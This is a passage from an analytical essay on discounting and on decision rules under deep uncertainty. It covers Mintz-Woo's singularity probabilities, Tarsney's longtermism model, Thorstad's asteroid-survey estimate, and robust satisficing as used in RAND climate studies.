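Mintz-Woo's second condition is demanding, because human-level machines would not by themselves make climate policy irrelevant. If they only made clean energy cheap, people would still live with the warming that earlier policies had allowed. But if AGI that arrives this century has a 5% chance of meeting the condition by 2100, multiplying by the 80% chance of arrival gives 4%, four times the figure for the whole third row. If the chance is 20%, the result is 16%, or about 0.24% a year, twice his rate for all three rows together. Well-being in 2100 would then count for about 77% as much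 as today's, instead of 91%. Nobody knows whether 5% or 20% is nearer the truth, but neither gives a negligible result.

If the surveys are unreliable, we should widen the range of probabilities we consider. Calling the probability negligible narrows the range to values near zero, which requires strong evidence. Mintz-Woo did not ask for such evidence elsewhere in the table. He described the chance of people leaving Earth as "even more speculative" than the chance of extinction, but still gave it 1%. He did warn that the smaller rates could exceed the extinction rate if technology advanced very rapidly, and he invited better estimates.

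### Distant benefits that may not last

A rate like Mintz-Woo's can also help decide whether effects thousands of years away should outweigh effects today. Tarsney compares spending $1 million on public health programmes in poor countries, which would provide about 10,000 years of healthy life, with spending it on reducing the danger of human extinction. Tarsney cautiously assumes that if everyone worked on nothing else for 1,000 years, they would raise humanity's chance of surviving those 1,000 years by one percentage point. The $1 million buys about two trillionths of that work, so it raises the chance by about 2 × 10⁻¹⁴.

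Even if the money prevents an extinction, the benefit may not last. A later catastrophe could destroy civilisation anyway. Or, if humans had died out, another intelligent species might eventually have taken their place. After either event, it no longer matters whether the money made a difference. The model's key parameter, r, is the yearly rate of such events, and it works like a discount rate. If p is the increase in the chance of survival and v is the yearly value of civilisation, and people never settle other stars, the money is worth roughly

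p × v / r

Tarsney counts only benefits that come more than 1,000 years from now. If the population stays about the same as today's, civilisation is worth 600,000 times as much each year as the whole health programme. Spending to prevent extinction therefore does more good than the health programme only if r is below 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ × 600,000, or 0.000000012, which is one event in about 80 million years. If people spread to other stars at a tenth of the speed of light, their resources grow with the cube of time, and r only has to be below 0.000135, or one event in about 7,400 years. The table gives the value of the spending as a multiple of the health programme's.

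| Nullifying events (r) | Civilisation stays on Earth | Civilisation settles the stars |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 years | 0.000012 | 0.00034 |
| 1 in 10,000 years | 0.00012 | 3.3 |
| 1 in 100,000 years | 0.0012 | 33,200 |
| 1 in 1 million years | 0.012 | 47 million |

In the first row, where the rate equals Stern's figure for extinction, the health programme does far better than work on extinction in both columns. Tarsney finds it plausible, but far from obvious, that r is low enough for work on extinction to come out ahead in the second column. He thinks the first column sets a very demanding standard, although his low estimate of what $1 million can achieve makes it stricter than it might be.

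Since nobody knows what r is, Tarsney asks how much credence in a favourable value would be enough. Suppose someone gives a 1 in 1,000 chance that people will settle the stars and, if they do, a 1 in 1,000 chance that r is no more than one in a million. The combined chance is one in a million, which reduces the 47 million to 47, so the work on extinction is still the better choice. But if the second credence is one in a million, the result falls to about 0.05 and the health programme is better. It is hard to imagine what evidence would justify choosing one of these two credences over the other.

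Tarsney thinks that very low credences in such possibilities are overconfident. One of his reviewers disagreed, suggesting that some of the more extravagant ones might have a chance as small as 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. Tarsney gives outcomes he cannot estimate a minimum weight, whereas Mintz-Woo gave such an outcome almost none. A minimum weight represents ignorance better, but with payoffs this large it can determine the answer. Tarsney acknowledges this problem, and concludes that the case for longtermism holds if we are willing to maximise expected value whatever the odds, but that it may depend on chances of 10⁻¹⁸ or less. People who are unwilling to base their choices on such small chances may reasonably prefer the health programme.

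Thorstad (2021), in *The scope of longtermism*, doubts that distant effects outweigh near ones in many real decisions. One reason is that large effects often fade. Hiroshima and Nagasaki had regained their pre-war populations by the mid-1950s. Another is that when we know little about an act's distant effects, the possible benefits and harms largely cancel out, although those who think we are clueless about such effects would dispute this. A third is that we may be unable to identify the acts that would help most. Treating seventeen particular children for blindness on particular days might greatly improve the world's future, but a donor choosing among half a dozen charities cannot know which children.

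Thorstad accepts that the distant effects of a survey of dangerous asteroids, funded by the US Congress, probably outweighed its near ones. The survey cost $70 million and mapped about 95% of the nearby asteroids more than a kilometre across. An asteroid of that size hits Earth about once every 600,000 years. Thorstad assumes that an undetected strike in the next century would have a one in a million chance of causing extinction, and that at least 10¹³ people may live in the future. He calculates that the survey cost about $7 per expected future life.

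These inputs actually give about $42,000, because the $7 figure leaves out the 1 in 6,000 chance of a strike during the century. That makes the survey worse value than charities that can save a life today for several thousand dollars. With 10¹⁵ future people, the cost falls to $420, and some estimates of the future population are vastly higher, so Thorstad's conclusion may still be right. But the conclusion then depends more on how many people will ever live than on the rate of asteroid impacts, which scientists can estimate fairly well.

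### Rules for a range

Other methods use a range of probabilities without reducing it to one number. Heal and Millner review several for climate policy. The table applies some of these methods, and one from a separate literature, to the act that costs 1 and yields 50, when the probability of the event is between 0.1% and 20%.

| Rule | What it needs besides the outcomes | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Best worst outcome | Nothing | Refuse |
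| Smallest possible regret | Nothing | Act |
| Best worst-case expected value | A range of probabilities | Refuse |
| Smooth ambiguity aversion | A range, weights within it and a degree of aversion | Depends on the weights and the aversion |
| Robust satisficing | A range, a way to measure parts of it and a standard of success | Depends on the measure and the standard |

The first two rules ignore probabilities. The first compares the worst results. At worst, acting loses 1 and doing nothing loses nothing, so this rule favors doing nothing. The second compares regret, which is the difference between what you got and the best you could have had. Regret is at most 1 for acting and 49 for doing nothing, so this rule favors acting. Neither result would change if the event's probability were one in a billion or 90%. Heal and Millner think such rules suit cases where we have no information about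 likelihood, but waste that information where we have it.

Worst-case expected value does use the range. For each option, we find the lowest expected value that any probability in the range gives, and then choose the option for which this value is highest. Acting scores −0.95 and doing nothing scores zero, so we refuse. Now suppose that the event is a disaster with a loss of 50 and that acting would prevent it. Acting still changes the expected value by 50p − 1, but it now scores −1, while doing nothing scores −10 because the worst case is a 20% chance of disaster. We therefore act. The rule favours insurance against an event over a bet on the event, even when both improve expected value by the same amount at every probability. This may suit people who mainly want to avoid disaster.

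A more serious problem is that only the ends of the range matter. In *Tough enough?*, Mogensen and Thorstad (2022) object that this gives the most extreme probabilities too much weight relative to moderate ones. They object to the Hurwicz rule, which mixes the best and worst expected values in fixed proportions, for the same reason. If the lower end of someone's range for a singularity is just the lowest number they were willing to defend, it seems odd for that number to determine what they do.

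Under smooth ambiguity aversion, we give every probability in the range a weight, work out the expected gain at each one, and take the weighted average after making losses count for more than equal gains. For simplicity, suppose only 0.1% and 20% are possible. With equal weights, we should act unless losses count more than about 9.5 times as much as gains. If 0.1% gets 90% of the weight, we should refuse even if losses count only twice as much.

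One objection is that the weights are the information we lacked, since anyone who has them can calculate a single probability, about 10% with equal weights and 2.1% with the others. Heal and Millner reply that the weights are subjective, while the probabilities within each model can come from data, and that it can be reasonable to treat the two kinds of knowledge differently. This defence works better for the climate than for a singularity, where the probabilities within each model are mostly judgements too.

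Heal and Millner report that aversion to uncertainty can raise or lower the best level of emission cuts, although in simulations with Nordhaus's model it increased the benefits of cutting. *Uncertainty, Social Valuation, and Climate Change Policy* (Barnett, Brock and colleagues, 2026) models research into a technology that would end carbon emissions. More aversion to uncertainty can increase spending on the research, because a discovery would remove a major source of uncertainty, but extreme aversion reduces spending because the research may fail. Barnett and colleagues do not think researchers should choose society's degree of aversion, so they calculate the consequences of several.

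### Good enough across the range

Robust satisficing looks for an option that does well enough over as much of the range as possible. If "well enough" means an expected gain of at least 1, the act in the example meets the standard whenever the probability is at least 4%, which is about 80% of the range, and doing nothing never meets it. But reasonable people could also choose "no expected loss" as the standard, which doing nothing always meets and the act meets over only about 90% of the range.

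Mogensen and Thorstad compare the rule to approval voting, in which people vote for every candidate they find acceptable. Suppose a carbon tax is the best option under 40% of the probabilities in the range, and combining a tax with subsidies is best under the other 60%. If we choose the option that is best most often, we choose the combination. But if there are two versions of the combination, each may be best under only 30%, and we would choose the tax. Counting how often each option is good enough, as in approval voting, can avoid this, because when one version is good enough, the other usually is too.

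Counting votes still requires a way to measure the range. About 90% of the range from 0.1% to 20% lies above the 2% threshold on an ordinary scale, but 43% does on a scale that gives every tenfold increase the same length. If we chose whichever option was best over more of the range, we would act on the first scale and refuse on the second. Measuring the range looks very much like giving probabilities to probabilities, which people facing deep uncertainty are supposed to be unable to do.

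Mogensen and Thorstad suggest a possible reply. If no single probability in the range is correct, then a measure of the range is not a probability of being correct. They are unsure how many people this will persuade, because supporters of the rule often call the probabilities "unknown", which suggests that correct ones exist.

Supporters usually apply the rule as part of robust decision making, a procedure that Robert Lempert and others developed at RAND. For example, a study that Lempert and David Robalino published in 2000 examined whether governments should combine carbon taxes with subsidies for clean technology. They built a computer model of people choosing how to use energy, and selected 1,611 combinations of plausible assumptions to represent possible futures. They then identified the five assumptions that mattered most to the decision, and measured how far a tax, a subsidy and a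 combination of the two fell short of the best policy in each future. The last step of the procedure is to search for futures in which the recommended policy fails, and to revise the policy or the set of futures if necessary.

Robalino and Lempert introduced probabilities late in their analysis, when they mapped which policy was better for different probabilities of severe climate damage and of an economy that departs from standard assumptions about learning and economies of scale. The combined policy was preferable when both probabilities were moderate or large. A government could use this result without knowing either probability precisely, just as someone can decide whether to take the act that costs 1 by judging whether the event's probability is above 2%.

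The procedure can also lead to options that nobody had considered. BSPS's *Institutional Decision-Making Heuristics* gives the example of planners who compare flood walls across many possible futures and use the results to design new walls. They may then find a wall that works well enough in nearly all the futures, so they no longer need to know which futures are likely.

However, the computer can only test futures that someone's model can produce, and those could easily leave out a singularity. Researchers can ask planners today whether they find the procedure useful, but Mogensen and Thorstad point out that nobody has yet been able to observe how its long-range decisions turn out. They conclude that the case for robust satisficing must rest mainly on whether its principles seem reasonable, though they allow that there could be indirect evidence that it works.
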